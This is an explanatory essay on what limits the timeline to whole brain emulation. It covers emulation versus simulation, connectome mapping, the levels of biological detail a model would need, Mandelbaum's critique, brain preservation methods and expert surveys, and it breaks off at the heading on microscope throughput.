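# What limits the timeline to whole brain emulation: technical bottlenecks, then ethics and policy

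## What a whole brain emulation is and what has to exist before one can run

Whole brain emulation, popularly called "uploading", is the proposed reproduction of a brain in software. Researchers would preserve a brain, measure its structure finely enough to see how its cells connect, and use those measurements to build a computer model that behaves as the original did because it runs the same processes. Nobody has yet done this convincingly for any animal. The nearest attempts are models of a worm, a fish larva and a fruit fly. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), Schons, the physician who led the field's latest survey, judges none of them fully accurate.

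Whole brain emulation was long a subject of science fiction and became a research programme in 2007. On 26 and 27 May, the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford University, brought together specialists in brain scanning, neurobiology, computing and nanotechnology to discuss what would have to exist before a human brain could be emulated. They set aside ethics, personal identity and economic consequences. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) then turned the workshop paper and the participants' additions into a roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, which they called a first draft.

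Sandberg and Bostrom's central hypothesis is that a complete record of a brain's parts, together with the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, should be enough to build an emulation, even if the builder doesn't understand how the brain thinks. Intelligence would emerge in the model as it does in the tissue. If that is right, the arrival date depends much more on how soon people can measure a brain and run the model than on whether anyone has explained consciousness. They think builders would still need some theory to know which measurements matter, and some knowledge of normal brain activity to tell whether the model works.

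These parts are mostly neurons, cells that carry signals. A typical neuron collects input through branching fibres. When the combined input pushes its voltage past a threshold, it sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down a longer fibre called the axon. The axon meets other cells at synapses. At most synapses, the arriving spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to spike. One neuron may connect to thousands of others. Synapses differ in strength, and their strength changes with activity. Learning and memory depend on this change, which is called plasticity. Other chemicals, called neuromodulators, act more diffusely and alter how whole groups of neurons respond. Nearly all of this has exceptions. Most neurons in the worm *C. elegans* seem to pass on smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes.

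### Emulation and simulation

In computing, an emulator lets one machine run another machine's software by reproducing the other machine's low-level operations. Sandberg and Bostrom borrowed the term and defined it formally. Suppose a system has an internal state x that changes under inputs I according to x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with state X, rule F and output function G, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, for the same inputs from nearly the same starting state. It emulates the first if, in addition, a one-to-one mapping between the two systems' states turns f into F, so that the outputs match because the internal dynamics match.

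Taken strictly, this standard would rule out emulating brains. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a copy that starts in a very slightly wrong state will drift away from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors stay below the noise already present in a living brain. The copy then behaves in a way the original might have. It may also run faster or slower than the original and still count as an emulation.

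The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the distinction and illustrates it with a language model (a program that learns to predict text) trained on one person's diary. The program may write convincingly in the diarist's style and repeat the diarist's opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, so many different brains could have produced the same pages, and more training on those pages would not tell them apart.

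On familiar questions, though, the two kinds of model can be hard to distinguish. Tests that stay close to the data used to build a model are therefore little help in deciding whether it is an emulation. More informative tests use new situations and deliberate disturbances, such as silencing a neuron in both the animal and the model. The vocabulary is also unsettled. Large language models are not emulations, but Schons calls them brain simulators "in a sense" in the Allen Institute's May 2026 article *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, and rejects that label in *Building Brains on a Computer* because their architecture is so unlike a brain's.

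How much of the inside has to match? Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the final edition of the survey, set a lowest bar, which they call a "minimal brain emulation". Such a model must

- cover approximately all the neurons of the brain;
- follow an accurate connectome, the map of the neurons and the synapses between them;
- represent the diversity of cell types;
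- treat each neuron as at least a "point neuron", an equation for the cell as a single electrical unit without a shape;
- work on the timescale of spikes, which is a matter of milliseconds.

They define a "whole brain" as at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. In an earlier preprint, they set the threshold at 90% of the neurons.

A model can meet all five conditions and still be a bad copy. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness, meaning how closely the model's predictions match measurements from the animal, as a separate quantity. The conditions also don't include plasticity, so a frozen-weights model, whose synapses never change in strength, could satisfy them and yet be unable to learn. Schons prefers a stricter working definition for what he calls biologically faithful emulation. It requires connections that grow and disappear, neurons modelled in several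 compartments, interacting neuromodulators and a virtual body. Which of these features a human emulation needs is an open empirical question. The answer affects the date because each additional feature means more to measure and compute.

### The steps from a brain to a running model

The work begins with technicians chemically fixing the brain to preserve its structure, then removing it. The fixed tissue has no activity to record, so the builders must get any data on how neurons fired from recordings made during life or from other brains. Laboratories routinely fix brain tissue, but Sandberg and Bostrom point out that emulation would involve much larger volumes with far less tolerance for damage.

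The next step is imaging. In the established method, a machine cuts the brain into slices tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick, and an electron microscope photographs each one. The slices have to be this thin because the finest axons measure about 50 nanometres across or less, and if the images blur them, researchers can't tell which cell each axon belongs to.

Tracing turns the images into a map called the connectome. Software aligns the images and follows each neuron from slice to slice, a step called segmentation. People then proofread the result, correcting the places where the software has split one neuron in two or merged two into one.

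A connectome records which neurons connect to which, and perhaps how large their synapses are. To turn it into a model, the builders also have to specify how readily each neuron fires, how quickly it recovers and how strongly each synapse affects its target. They do this by writing an equation for each neuron and filling in its parameters. Schons estimates that even one digital neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of parameters. The best source for their values is a recording of the living brain, made with electrodes or with fluorescent proteins that light up when a neuron is active. Where no recordings exist, the builders have to infer the values from structure, and Zanichelli and colleagues warn that this leaves many of them undetermined. The same recordings are later used to check the finished model.

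The field's view of what this work involves has changed since 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom divided the task into scanning, interpreting the scan and simulating, and expected to estimate the parameters mostly from scan data. Zanichelli and colleagues divide it into recording activity, mapping structure and modelling, which makes studying living brains a separate requirement.

Running the model means repeatedly computing the next state of every neuron and synapse. The hardware needs enough memory to hold all of these states, and fast enough links to pass spikes between neurons.

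The last step is to connect the model to a simulated or mechanical body. This connection has to turn light, sound and touch into signals for the model's sensory neurons, turn the output of its motor neurons into movement, and supply the hormones and other chemical signals that a brain ordinarily gets from the rest of the organism. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that a partial body will do. One group has already built a crude version for a fish larva. A simplified network with two cameras for eyes steers a swimming robot, which holds its position in moving water by sight alone. The network averages over populations of neurons, so it falls well short of an emulation.

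### Scale

The survey follows five organisms. Zanichelli and colleagues give these figures:

| Organism | Neurons | Brain volume (mm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*, adult) | about 300 | 0.002 (whole body) |
| Zebrafish larva (5–7 days old) | about 100,000 | 0.08 |
| Fruit fly (adult) | about 140,000 | 0.04 |
| Mouse (adult) | about 70 million | 420–460 |
| Human (adult) | about 86 billion | 1–1.5 million |

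Neuron count and brain volume do not grow in proportion. A fly brain has more neurons than a zebrafish larva's in half the space. From mouse to human, the number of neurons rises about 1,200-fold, while the volume rises between 2,200- and 3,600-fold. Imaging effort depends on volume, whereas the effort of running a model depends on the number of neurons and synapses, so moving to a human brain increases the imaging work more than the neuron count would suggest. Synapse counts widen the gap between insects and mammals, since the whole fly brain has about 50 million synapses and a single cubic millimetre of mouse brain has roughly ten times as many.

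### Why the slowest step sets the date

Success at one step does not make up for failure at another. Biologists published the wiring of the worm C. elegans in 1986, but there is still no convincing digital worm because they lack adequate recordings of its neurons during behaviour. The best recordings capture only about half of the neurons, for only minutes at a time, partly because a crawling worm bends and swings its head too fast for the tracking software.

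The opposite case is a 2024 simulation at Fudan University in China, which reached human scale without a map of a human brain's wiring. Schons describes how researchers there ran a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics processors. They simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of natural speed, which took about ten hours. Because no human connectome exists, they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show single cells. They gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number.

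Different groups develop the various methods in parallel, so emulation first becomes possible when the last method is ready. Suppose, for illustration, that whole-brain imaging matures in 2035, tracing in 2040 and the assignment of behaviour in 2060. Emulation becomes possible in 2060, and spending a billion dollars to bring imaging forward to 2030 would not change that date. Since all such dates are guesses and any step could take longer than expected, emulation tends to become possible later than even the latest of the individual best guesses.

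Two things complicate this rule. First, the steps affect each other. A scan that also labelled the proteins at each synapse would be harder to make, but it would give modellers clues to synaptic strength that plain electron microscopy largely lacks, so the emulation could be finished sooner even if imaging took longer. Second, an emulation would still take years after the last method matured, because the imaging, tracing and fitting for any given brain happen in sequence. As for which step is slowest now, the survey team's summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), identifies the supply of good experimental data as the main barrier to better models, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

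### Three milestones

People who forecast "human brain emulation" may have different events in mind. The least demanding is what Sandberg and Bostrom call a species-generic emulation, a model that shows the full range of typical human behaviour and learning without being a copy of any particular person. Its builders could take the wiring from one brain, recordings from others and the properties of cell types from many tissue samples. The 1986 worm connectome was a composite of five animals. But Zanichelli and colleagues report that as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ even between worms of the same age and sex, so a blend of several wiring diagrams may not work as any one of them does.

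An emulation that preserves a particular person has to get exactly those differences right. Sandberg and Bostrom's test is that its activity resembles the original brain's more than any other brain's and that it keeps most of the person's memories and skills. For an animal, someone who knew it should be able to recognise it. The scan destroys the person's only brain, so the builders can't fill in a ruined slice from a second specimen. They can record that person's individual neurons beforehand only in tiny regions during medical treatment, so they would have to read nearly everything about how those neurons behave from the preserved tissue. This milestone could come much later than a generic emulation but not before it, because a working copy of one person already shows the human range of behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom list whether the copy would *be* the person as a separate criterion,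 but they don't examine this philosophical question.

Deployment, the use of working emulations outside the project that made them, should be dated separately from the first working emulation. An hour's conversation would take five days at the speed of the Fudan model. The first human emulation might well be as slow, fill a data centre and lack the legal standing that would let anyone employ it or sell its services. Sandberg and Bostrom include a criterion for an emulation that could perform all the tasks of a normal human job, but this measures only ability. An emulation could meet it for years before anyone had the permission or money to put it to work.

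## How much biological detail has to be copied

Emulating a brain would not require tracking every atom if, at some level of description, finer detail stopped affecting the behaviour that matters. This property, called scale separation, can arise when the processes in a system differ by orders of magnitude in size, energy or speed, so that the large, slow ones become independent of the details of the small, fast ones. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of a laser, whose light grows and fades in patterns that physicists can predict without following individual atoms. Computers also have this property, which is why an emulator can reproduce a machine's bits and ignore the electric currents that carry them. Turbulent fluids lack it, so predicting the large swirls requires computing the small ones too.

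Nobody knows whether the brain has a cut-off, a level of detail below which a model can ignore what happens, or where it would lie. Experimenters can sway a sensory decision by stimulating a single neuron, so very small disturbances sometimes grow into differences in behaviour. This is a reason to model neurons individually, but it doesn't settle how much of each neuron's interior a model needs. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that the cut-off may come at the synapse, where a simple rule for signals and synaptic strength could replace the chemistry. About 200 chemical species take part in synaptic plasticity, but many may be redundant ways of doing a few jobs, and they think a handful of variables per synapse would very likely cover most of what researchers observe. Another possibility is that a model could ignore individual molecules and track only their concentrations. They accept that whole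 brain emulation would be infeasible if there were no cut-off.

### The ladder of levels

At the 2007 workshop, John Fiala proposed a series of levels for modeling a brain, which Sandberg and Bostrom later adapted. In their version, each level from 4 to 10 includes everything in the level before it and adds more detail.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | Information processing in high-level terms, as in classic AI |
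| 2. Brain region connectivity | Whole regions as modules, wired in a pattern common to the species |
| 3. Analog network population | The average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Individual spikes, firing properties and changing synapses |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels (pores that let charged atoms through the cell membrane), currents, voltages and the state of modulation |
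| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites in each part of the cell |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8. States of protein complexes | How proteins have assembled into larger units |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where those units sit inside the cell |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and random behaviour of each molecule |
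| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Emulating the brain at a more detailed level requires less understanding of how it works but more data. At level 1, builders would have to know what each part of the brain computes. At level 10, they could rely on well-understood mechanics, but they would need to locate every molecule and have a computer that could simulate how they all move.

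An informal poll at the workshop produced a rough consensus that the sufficient level lies between 4 and 6. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought the first emulations might need elements from levels 8 and 9, although mature ones could run mostly at 4 or 5. Fiala thought that level 4 was the minimum needed to capture what is specific to one person's brain, and that fully accounting for what ion channels and internal signalling contribute probably requires level 6 or finer. These were guesses by a small group (the roadmap names thirteen participants), and nobody yet had an emulation to test them on. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still listed the question as unresolved.

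The first emulation may need more detail than later ones because its builders won't yet know what they can leave out. A forecast based on the least detailed model that could work is therefore likely to give too early a date.

Few people expect emulation to require copying the brain in quantum-level detail, and Sandberg and Bostrom rate quantum effects as very unlikely to matter for it. They cite estimates that the relevant quantum states in a neuron would break down within about a ten-trillionth of a second, far too fast to influence its firing. Some physicists have proposed that quantum effects are central to thought, and supporters of this idea answer that some mechanism might protect those states. If they were right, builders would need a quantum computer and a different way of scanning.

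### The disputed ingredients

Most of the argument concerns features that a wiring diagram leaves out, such as cell type. Some excitatory neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, fire regularly while others fire in bursts, so a model that used the same equation for both would send the wrong pattern of spikes to every cell they connect to. Researchers disagree about how many types there are. Sandberg and Bostrom report about thirty named types and an estimate as high as 10,000. A neuron's shape often helps identify its type, but neurons that look alike can behave differently. For one well-studied kind of cortical neuron, findings conflict on whether shape predicts firing pattern.

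Receptors, the proteins a receiving neuron uses to detect chemical signals, raise a similar problem. Some synapses, called "silent" synapses, look normal under an electron microscope but lack working AMPA receptors and transmit little or nothing until stimulation activates them. An emulation built from the images alone would treat these synapses as working connections, so Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that builders may have to detect at least the AMPA receptors separately.

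Gap junctions are channels that join two neurons directly, letting current pass without a chemical messenger. A model without them would lack part of the circuit. The 1986 worm map contained about 600 of them alongside some 5,000 chemical synapses, and Zanichelli and colleagues say researchers still often capture them incompletely. They also describe BAAIWorm, a 2024 model of 136 of the worm's neurons attached to a simulated body. When its builders removed the neurons' branches or the connections between neurons, including gap junctions, the network's activity broke down and the simulated worm had trouble moving forward. This evidence comes from a simulation, and gap junctions seem to be much rarer in mammals, though they occur in the retina and parts of the brainstem.

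The evidence for including neuromodulators and neuropeptides (small protein-like signalling molecules) is stronger because it comes from living animals. These chemicals can switch a network from one pattern of firing to another, and they affect mood, learning and perception. An emulation without them would have the right connections but lack the brain's usual means of changing how those connections work. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also communicate through chemicals released outside synapses. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, and no model of the worm includes them.

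Undiscovered neuromodulators now look harder to implement in an emulation than Sandberg and Bostrom expected in 2008. They thought these chemicals would very likely matter but would be only a minor problem to implement, because they would resemble the known ones. Adding a chemical to a model is easy once someone has measured what it does, but fluorescent sensors that show release in living tissue exist for only about 12 to 15 neuromodulators and neuropeptides.

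Glia are the brain's non-neuronal support cells. They insulate axons, which speeds up signals, and they regulate the fluid around synapses. They also pass calcium waves to one another and can excite or inhibit nearby neurons. A model that ignored glia might predict the next few spikes correctly but miss influences that build up over seconds. Sandberg and Bostrom call it only "possible" that an emulation would need them. Simulating glia in as much detail as neurons would increase storage at least tenfold, but the computing load would rise less because glia change slowly.

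Neurons do some of their computing in their dendrites, the branching fibres that collect input. Signals that arrive close together on a branch can have a combined effect that differs from their sum, so parts of one neuron can act like a small network. A point neuron model has no branches and doesn't represent where an input arrives, so it responds identically to two signals on the same branch or on separate branches, even where the real cell would not. Sandberg and Bostrom doubt that a point model can capture all of this, but they cite a review that found models with a few compartments per neuron can handle most of the computations known to matter.

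The necessary detail also depends on how long the emulation is meant to run. Some regions of the adult brain grow new neurons, which takes more than a week. An emulation that only had to be faithful for a few days could probably ignore this process, but one meant to form memories over years might have to include it.

### What extra detail costs

Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but very little of their chemistry. To find a particular receptor, technicians have to add a label that binds to it and then image the label. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that imaging an entire worm at a resolution of 10 nanometres would produce 4 to 12 terabytes of data per colour. Ten colours would therefore produce 40 to 120 terabytes. The data for a human brain, which has hundreds of millions of times the worm's volume, would also grow in proportion to the number of colours.

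A more detailed model also needs more memory to run. Most of it goes to synapses because there are so many of them. Modelling how they temporarily strengthen or weaken with repeated use usually takes one to three extra variables per synapse. Sandberg and Bostrom use a round figure of 10¹⁵ compartments for a human brain, about one per synapse, so each one-byte variable added to every compartment takes up a petabyte, or a million gigabytes.

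A wrong guess about which biological details matter could set a project back by years. A team can add a missing property to its model if it has already measured that property. Otherwise it would have to stain, image and trace another brain, because the scan destroyed the first one, and no other brain will do if the aim was to copy a particular person. Recording everything that might matter would guard against this, but it would make the first scan slower and more expensive, possibly for the sake of molecules that turn out to be irrelevant.

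### Settling the question in small animals

Zanichelli and colleagues propose experiments to find out which biological features a faithful model needs before anyone attempts to emulate a large brain. Under their "detail-first" strategy, researchers would record neural activity, map the wiring and measure the molecules in the same individual worms, zebrafish larvae and fruit flies. The worm is probably the only common laboratory animal that can currently be modelled in extreme detail, and an ordinary computer can run such models.

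One way to test whether a worm emulation needs neuropeptides is to build two models of the same worm, one with them and one without, and see whether each correctly predicts what the animal does after experimenters silence various neurons. If both succeed, builders have some reason to leave neuropeptides out, but if only the fuller model does, they have to keep them. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed much the same test in 2008, comparing models at several resolutions with the system they copy, but the data for it barely existed then.

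The results might not apply to people. Most of the worm's neurons don't appear to spike, and it relies unusually heavily on signals outside its synapses, so researchers who study it could overestimate the importance of neuropeptides and learn little about the timing of spikes. Zebrafish are a better guide because they are vertebrates and their neurons spike as ours do. But a feature that doesn't affect how a fish larva swims might matter for human memory or speech, so researchers would have to repeat the tests in a mammal.

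The work also takes a lot of time. Zanichelli and colleagues mention a 2023 proposal to measure how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs. Its proposers expect the experiments to take thousands of hours and have not published a budget. The other half of the strategy is to develop scanning and computing for mammalian brains in parallel, but until the small-animal results arrive, the people designing those scanners will have to guess which molecules to label.

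### Mandelbaum's case against optimism

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum thinks the question of detail undermines the whole case for emulation as a shortcut to machine intelligence or immortality. His argument in *Everything and More* (2022) runs roughly as follows:

1. Emulation is attractive because copying the connectome is supposed to be enough.
2. Chemistry that the connectome leaves out affects how people feel and act.
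3. So either consciousness depends on the brain's particular biology, or the functions that make up a mind operate below the level of the neuron.
4. If consciousness depends on biology, an emulation may lack it, and without it may have no motivation and perhaps no beliefs.
5. If the functions operate below the neuron, builders will need far more knowledge and data, and emulation recedes into the distance.

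Computationalists, who hold that thinking is a kind of computation, can answer much of this argument using Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. Mandelbaum's opening premise describes their proposal poorly. They ask for all the relevant properties of a brain, their preferred range of detail extends to chemical concentrations, and they say that modelling every modulatory interaction is "probably crucial". The premise better fits the popular idea that a person simply is their wiring.

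The evidence for the second premise is good. Mandelbaum points out that every neuron and synapse in the worm's connectome is subject to neuromodulation, that antidepressants act on serotonin without changing the wiring, and that testosterone levels help predict aggression. This counts against a model made only of wiring, but it doesn't show that a model can't include the chemistry. Hormones may even be among the easier things to add. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the body has 2,000 to 2,500 small-molecule compounds, most of which take seconds or longer to change, and they expect a model of them to be relatively simple compared with a model of the brain.

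A computationalist can therefore accept that some of the mind's functions operate below the level of the neuron. Mandelbaum replies that the lower the level, the more builders will need to know. But builders working at a lower level need more measurements and less insight into how the brain as a whole produces thought, which is the only kind of knowledge Sandberg and Bostrom hoped to do without. Mandelbaum also warns that emulation would be entirely unfeasible, even in the medium to long term, if it required copying the brain molecule by molecule. He is probably right about that, but he gives no evidence that emulation requires such copying. His examples concern the amounts of various chemicals and their effects on neurons, which belong at levels 5 and 6, while individual molecules belong at level 10. He does establish that forecasts of emulation based on the progress of wiring diagrams will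 be too early.

That leaves the possibility that consciousness requires a biological brain, a view associated with the philosopher Ned Block. One argument for it draws on experiments in which people glimpse twelve letters in three rows. They seem to see all twelve but can report only three or four. If the experimenter then asks about a particular row, though, they can report three or four letters from it, whichever row it is. Block concludes that people experience more than they can access, so consciousness can't consist in information being available to the rest of the mind. Mandelbaum claims only that Block's theory is still a serious contender, which is fair, and he grants that the two main rival theories are compatible with conscious emulations.

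The argument that an emulation without feelings would do nothing is much weaker. Mandelbaum argues that wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so a copy without feelings might have no reason to act. But he also assumes, for the sake of argument, that mental events are physical and that a computer could compute all neural events. A model that reproduced those events would send the same commands to its muscles as the original brain, whether or not it felt anything. It would work on a problem whenever the original would have, even if we refused to call this motivation. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise say that an emulation able to hold a job doesn't depend on any strong metaphysical assumption, while a conscious one does. If Block is right, working emulations needn't arrive any later, though people who hope to live on as one would have less reason to pay for them.

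Mandelbaum's last point is that many people think of themselves as calm or energetic, and a wiring diagram leaves such traits out. The builders of a generic emulation could use typical chemical levels, but to copy a particular person they would need that person's own levels, and scanning may lose the neuromodulators that were diffusing through the brain at the time. That loss may be tolerable. Sandberg and Bostrom note that people have recovered with their identity intact after near-drowning in cold water temporarily stopped their brain activity, and they expect a scanned person to lose mainly the most recent memories. The builders would have to read more lasting differences from the preserved tissue, such as how many receptors of each kind a person's synapses carry.

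## Preserving and imaging a whole human brain

Imaging can capture only what survives death and storage. Once the heart stops, brain cells run out of oxygen and begin to break down, and within minutes it becomes harder to push fluid through the brain's blood vessels. A preservation method has to stop this damage while the finest fibres are still intact. The usual standard is that tissue be "traceable", meaning that someone with good enough images could follow every synapse back to the neurons that form it.

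### Fixation and cold storage

Aldehydes such as formaldehyde halt the damage by forming chemical bridges between proteins, which lock the tissue in place. The fastest way to deliver them is perfusion, in which a pump washes out the blood and sends fixative through the vessels, close to every cell. Brain banks often immerse the removed brain in fixative instead, which soaks in from the surface over days while deeper tissue keeps decaying. Either way, electrical activity stops and the differences in charge across cell membranes disappear.

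A fixed brain may have to wait decades for a suitable scanner. The simplest option is to leave it in fluid. Garrood, Keberle and colleagues say in *Aldehyde-based cryopreservation of whole brains* that this can maintain the tissue's shape for many decades, but that antibodies gradually stop recognising some of its molecules. A scan that used antibodies to find receptors might then miss some of them. Embedding the tissue in resin preserves fine structure very well, but according to the review *Structural brain preservation*, it removes lipids (the fatty molecules that make up membranes) and doesn't work on whole brains, so technicians would have to cut the brain up first.

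Cold slows chemical change, but ice crystals damage cells. Cryoprotectants, a kind of antifreeze, replace much of the water and let the tissue cool into a glass without forming ice, a process called vitrification. In an unfixed brain, cryoprotectants also draw water out of the cells. A 2026 abstract reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation describes vitrified rabbit brains that showed no visible ice damage but had shrunk enough to obscure anatomical detail. Human samples from the same project had dehydrated but mostly intact cells and synapses, though they all came from one brain, according to *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, a critical reading of the work.

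Vitrified tissue can regain some function. In 2026 Alex German's group recorded electrical activity from a mouse brain that they had vitrified and rewarmed. The neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, who wasn't involved, told IFLScience (*Can cryopreserved brains be brought back?*) that researchers had previously managed this only with thin slices. Emulation requires clear images of the tissue, not working tissue, and shrinkage makes those images harder to get.

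Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation avoids most of the shrinkage by fixing the brain first. The fixed tissue no longer decays, so technicians can add cryoprotectant over several hours and then cool the brain. *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, an account by the inventor of the method, describes how the foundation tested it for a prize. The neuroscientist Ken Hayworth, who started the foundation, watched the inventor preserve a rabbit brain and a pig brain over three days, and kept the samples sealed with tamper-proof stickers whenever he wasn't watching them. He then imaged randomly chosen pieces at resolutions of 8 and 16 nanometres. He and a second judge, Sebastian Seung, traced neurons through the images and awarded the prize. The foundation published a selection of the pig images in *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images*.

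This is good evidence that the method can preserve a large brain's wiring, but it comes from samples, because nobody can yet image a whole pig brain in such detail. The conditions were also ideal, since the inventor could start surgery on an unconscious animal while its heart was still beating. The law doesn't allow this with a human being.

### What delay does to the brain

Nectome, which the method's inventor now runs, has spent years adapting it for people who choose medically assisted death. The patient would take a blood thinner and then the lethal medication. Once the patient was declared dead, surgeons would connect a pump to the circulation, wash out the blood, and perfuse the fixative and then cryoprotectant. The brain would then be stored at about −32 °C.

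Nectome reported testing this sequence on pigs in a 2026 preprint, whose abstract appears in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain*. The preprint describes the brains as traceable and reports that surgeons have about 14 minutes after cardiac arrest to start washing out the blood. When they started nearer 18 minutes, the cells had clearly broken down, according to Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026). Nectome works to a limit of 12 minutes and reports completing the surgery on a pig in four and a half minutes.

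Andrew Critch, a cofounder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, watched the procedure on a rat as an outside observer. He timed a five-minute delay after the rat's heart stopped, and later used a random number generator to choose slices of its brain for electron microscopy. Half the brain was kept overnight at −32 °C and the other half at 60 °C, to imitate at least a week at room temperature. After consulting several neuroscientists, he judged both halves traceable and recommended investing $550,000 in the company. The test was stricter than most demonstrations, but the evidence for preservation after death still comes mainly from a company that sells it, in a preprint that has not passed peer review.

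The exact limit is uncertain too. Some researchers claim that adequate perfusion becomes impossible after 10 to 30 minutes without blood flow. Nobody had examined that claim systematically, so Kalfus, Ward and colleagues, one of whom is Nectome's chief scientist, set out to review the evidence.

Results on human brains are much worse. Nectome's inventor perfused the brain of a 46-year-old man about 90 minutes after his death from assisted dying and calls it the best-preserved whole human brain they have seen. Hayworth examined the images and did not think the brain was traceable. There was swelling around the capillaries, the tissue between the cell bodies was indistinct, and some regions had received no fixative.

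Brain banks often work with longer delays. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* describes a case in which pathologists removed a woman's brain 20 hours after her death and kept it in fixative for two weeks. A small sample still showed synapses and the vesicles inside them, but holes had opened throughout the surrounding tissue. *Preservation of cellular structure via immersion fixation in brain banking* reports that researchers could follow myelinated axons, those with an insulating sheath, from one image to the next in brains from people who had died up to 27 hours earlier. Myelinated axons are among the easier fibres to follow. A complete wiring diagram also requires tracing the thin fibres without sheaths, and holes and blurred membranes interfere most with tracing those.

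Preparing a brain for cold storage by immersion is also slow. Garrood and colleagues find that cryoprotectant takes about ten months to spread evenly through a fixed human brain, and that cooling the brain too early causes ice damage. Nectome took about nine hours to perfuse a rat with fixative and cryoprotectant.

For now, a human emulation would have to start with someone whose death was planned, with surgeons ready to begin preservation within minutes. A generic emulation might need only one suitable volunteer. Anyone who hoped to be emulated as an individual would have to die under these conditions themselves, which rules out most sudden deaths.

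### Does a preserved brain still contain its memories?

Even if the neurons in a preserved brain can be traced, the brain may lack other information that an emulation needs. Nobody has yet decoded a memory from preserved tissue, so the best available substitute is expert opinion. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists and asked them to assume that aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation had gone perfectly. The median estimate was a 41% chance that the brain would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. Opinion was split, with answers clustering around 10% and 75%.

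Survey respondents also estimated the chance that such a brain could in theory yield an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memory behaviour. The median was 40% if the builders had recordings only from other members of the species, and 62% if they had also recorded the same animal's brain cells before it died. Many respondents evidently think that some of the properties that determine how an individual's neurons behave would be hard to recover from structure. This would make it harder to copy a particular person, because recordings from living brain cells cover only tiny parts of a human brain.

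These numbers are uncertain. Only 7.3% of the conference attendees and 12.1% of the memory specialists whom the researchers contacted responded. The specialists were more pessimistic about decoding memories, with a median of 30% against 50%, but the sample included only 33 of them and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Physicians are more sceptical. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026), in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, asked 334 American doctors about a patient whose brain had been preserved within minutes and was intact down to the synapses. The median doctor gave a 25.5% chance that the brain retained enough memory and personality for revival to be possible, even in the distant future. Most doctors don't study how memory works, so this estimate is less informative than their views on the procedure. About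 71% would allow a dying patient to take the blood thinner heparin to aid preservation, and 44% would make it legal to start preservation once the patient was unconscious from the lethal medication but still had a heartbeat, while 29% were opposed. Such a change in the law could bring human preservation much closer to the conditions of the prizewinning pig experiment.

### Electron microscopy

Unstained brain tissue scatters electrons weakly and produces a faint image, so technicians soak the fixed tissue in osmium tetroxide, a heavy-metal compound that binds to cell membranes. They then replace the water with resin, let it harden, and slice the block with a diamond knife. At 30 nanometres per slice, one millimetre of tissue becomes about 33,000 slices. The microscope scans each slice with an electron beam to build a greyscale image of the cell outlines. In a variant called FIB-SEM, an ion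 beam shaves a thin layer from the face of the block between images, which gives resolutions as fine as 4 nanometres. Hayworth used this method to judge the prize.

Staining becomes harder as the tissue gets larger, because osmium penetrates slowly and changes the tissue's volume, which can crack it. *ODeCO* presents a twelve-step protocol that gets osmium through an entire mouse brain without cracking it. A human brain is more than 2,000 times larger, so researchers would probably cut it into blocks before staining and then have to match up the severed fibres across every cut.

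Antibodies tagged with metal particles can reveal a little of the molecular detail that electron microscopy misses, but they label only one or two kinds of protein in a slice. That is too few for an emulation that has to include receptor types, ion channels and neuropeptides.

### Expansion microscopy

An ordinary light microscope can't separate objects closer together than about 200 nanometres, four times the width of the finest axons. Expansion microscopy gets around this limit by enlarging the tissue. Technicians form a gel throughout the sample, using a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies, and attach the tissue's proteins to it. They loosen the tissue with heat or chemicals so it won't resist stretching, then add water. The gel swells and moves the proteins apart while keeping their arrangement. Repeating the process with a second gel can enlarge the tissue sixteen to twenty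 times in each direction.

A version of expansion microscopy called LICONN can distinguish details about 20 nanometres apart across the image and 50 nanometres apart in depth. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide, so the depth resolution is barely enough to trace them. Uneven swelling of the tissue could also distort the map.

The main advantage of imaging expanded tissue is that it can show where particular receptors and other proteins are. Technicians label these proteins with fluorescent antibodies and can photograph perhaps four to six of them in one pass. They can then wash out those labels and apply others, reaching about 20 proteins in total, though each extra round takes more microscope time.

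### How many microscopes, for how long?

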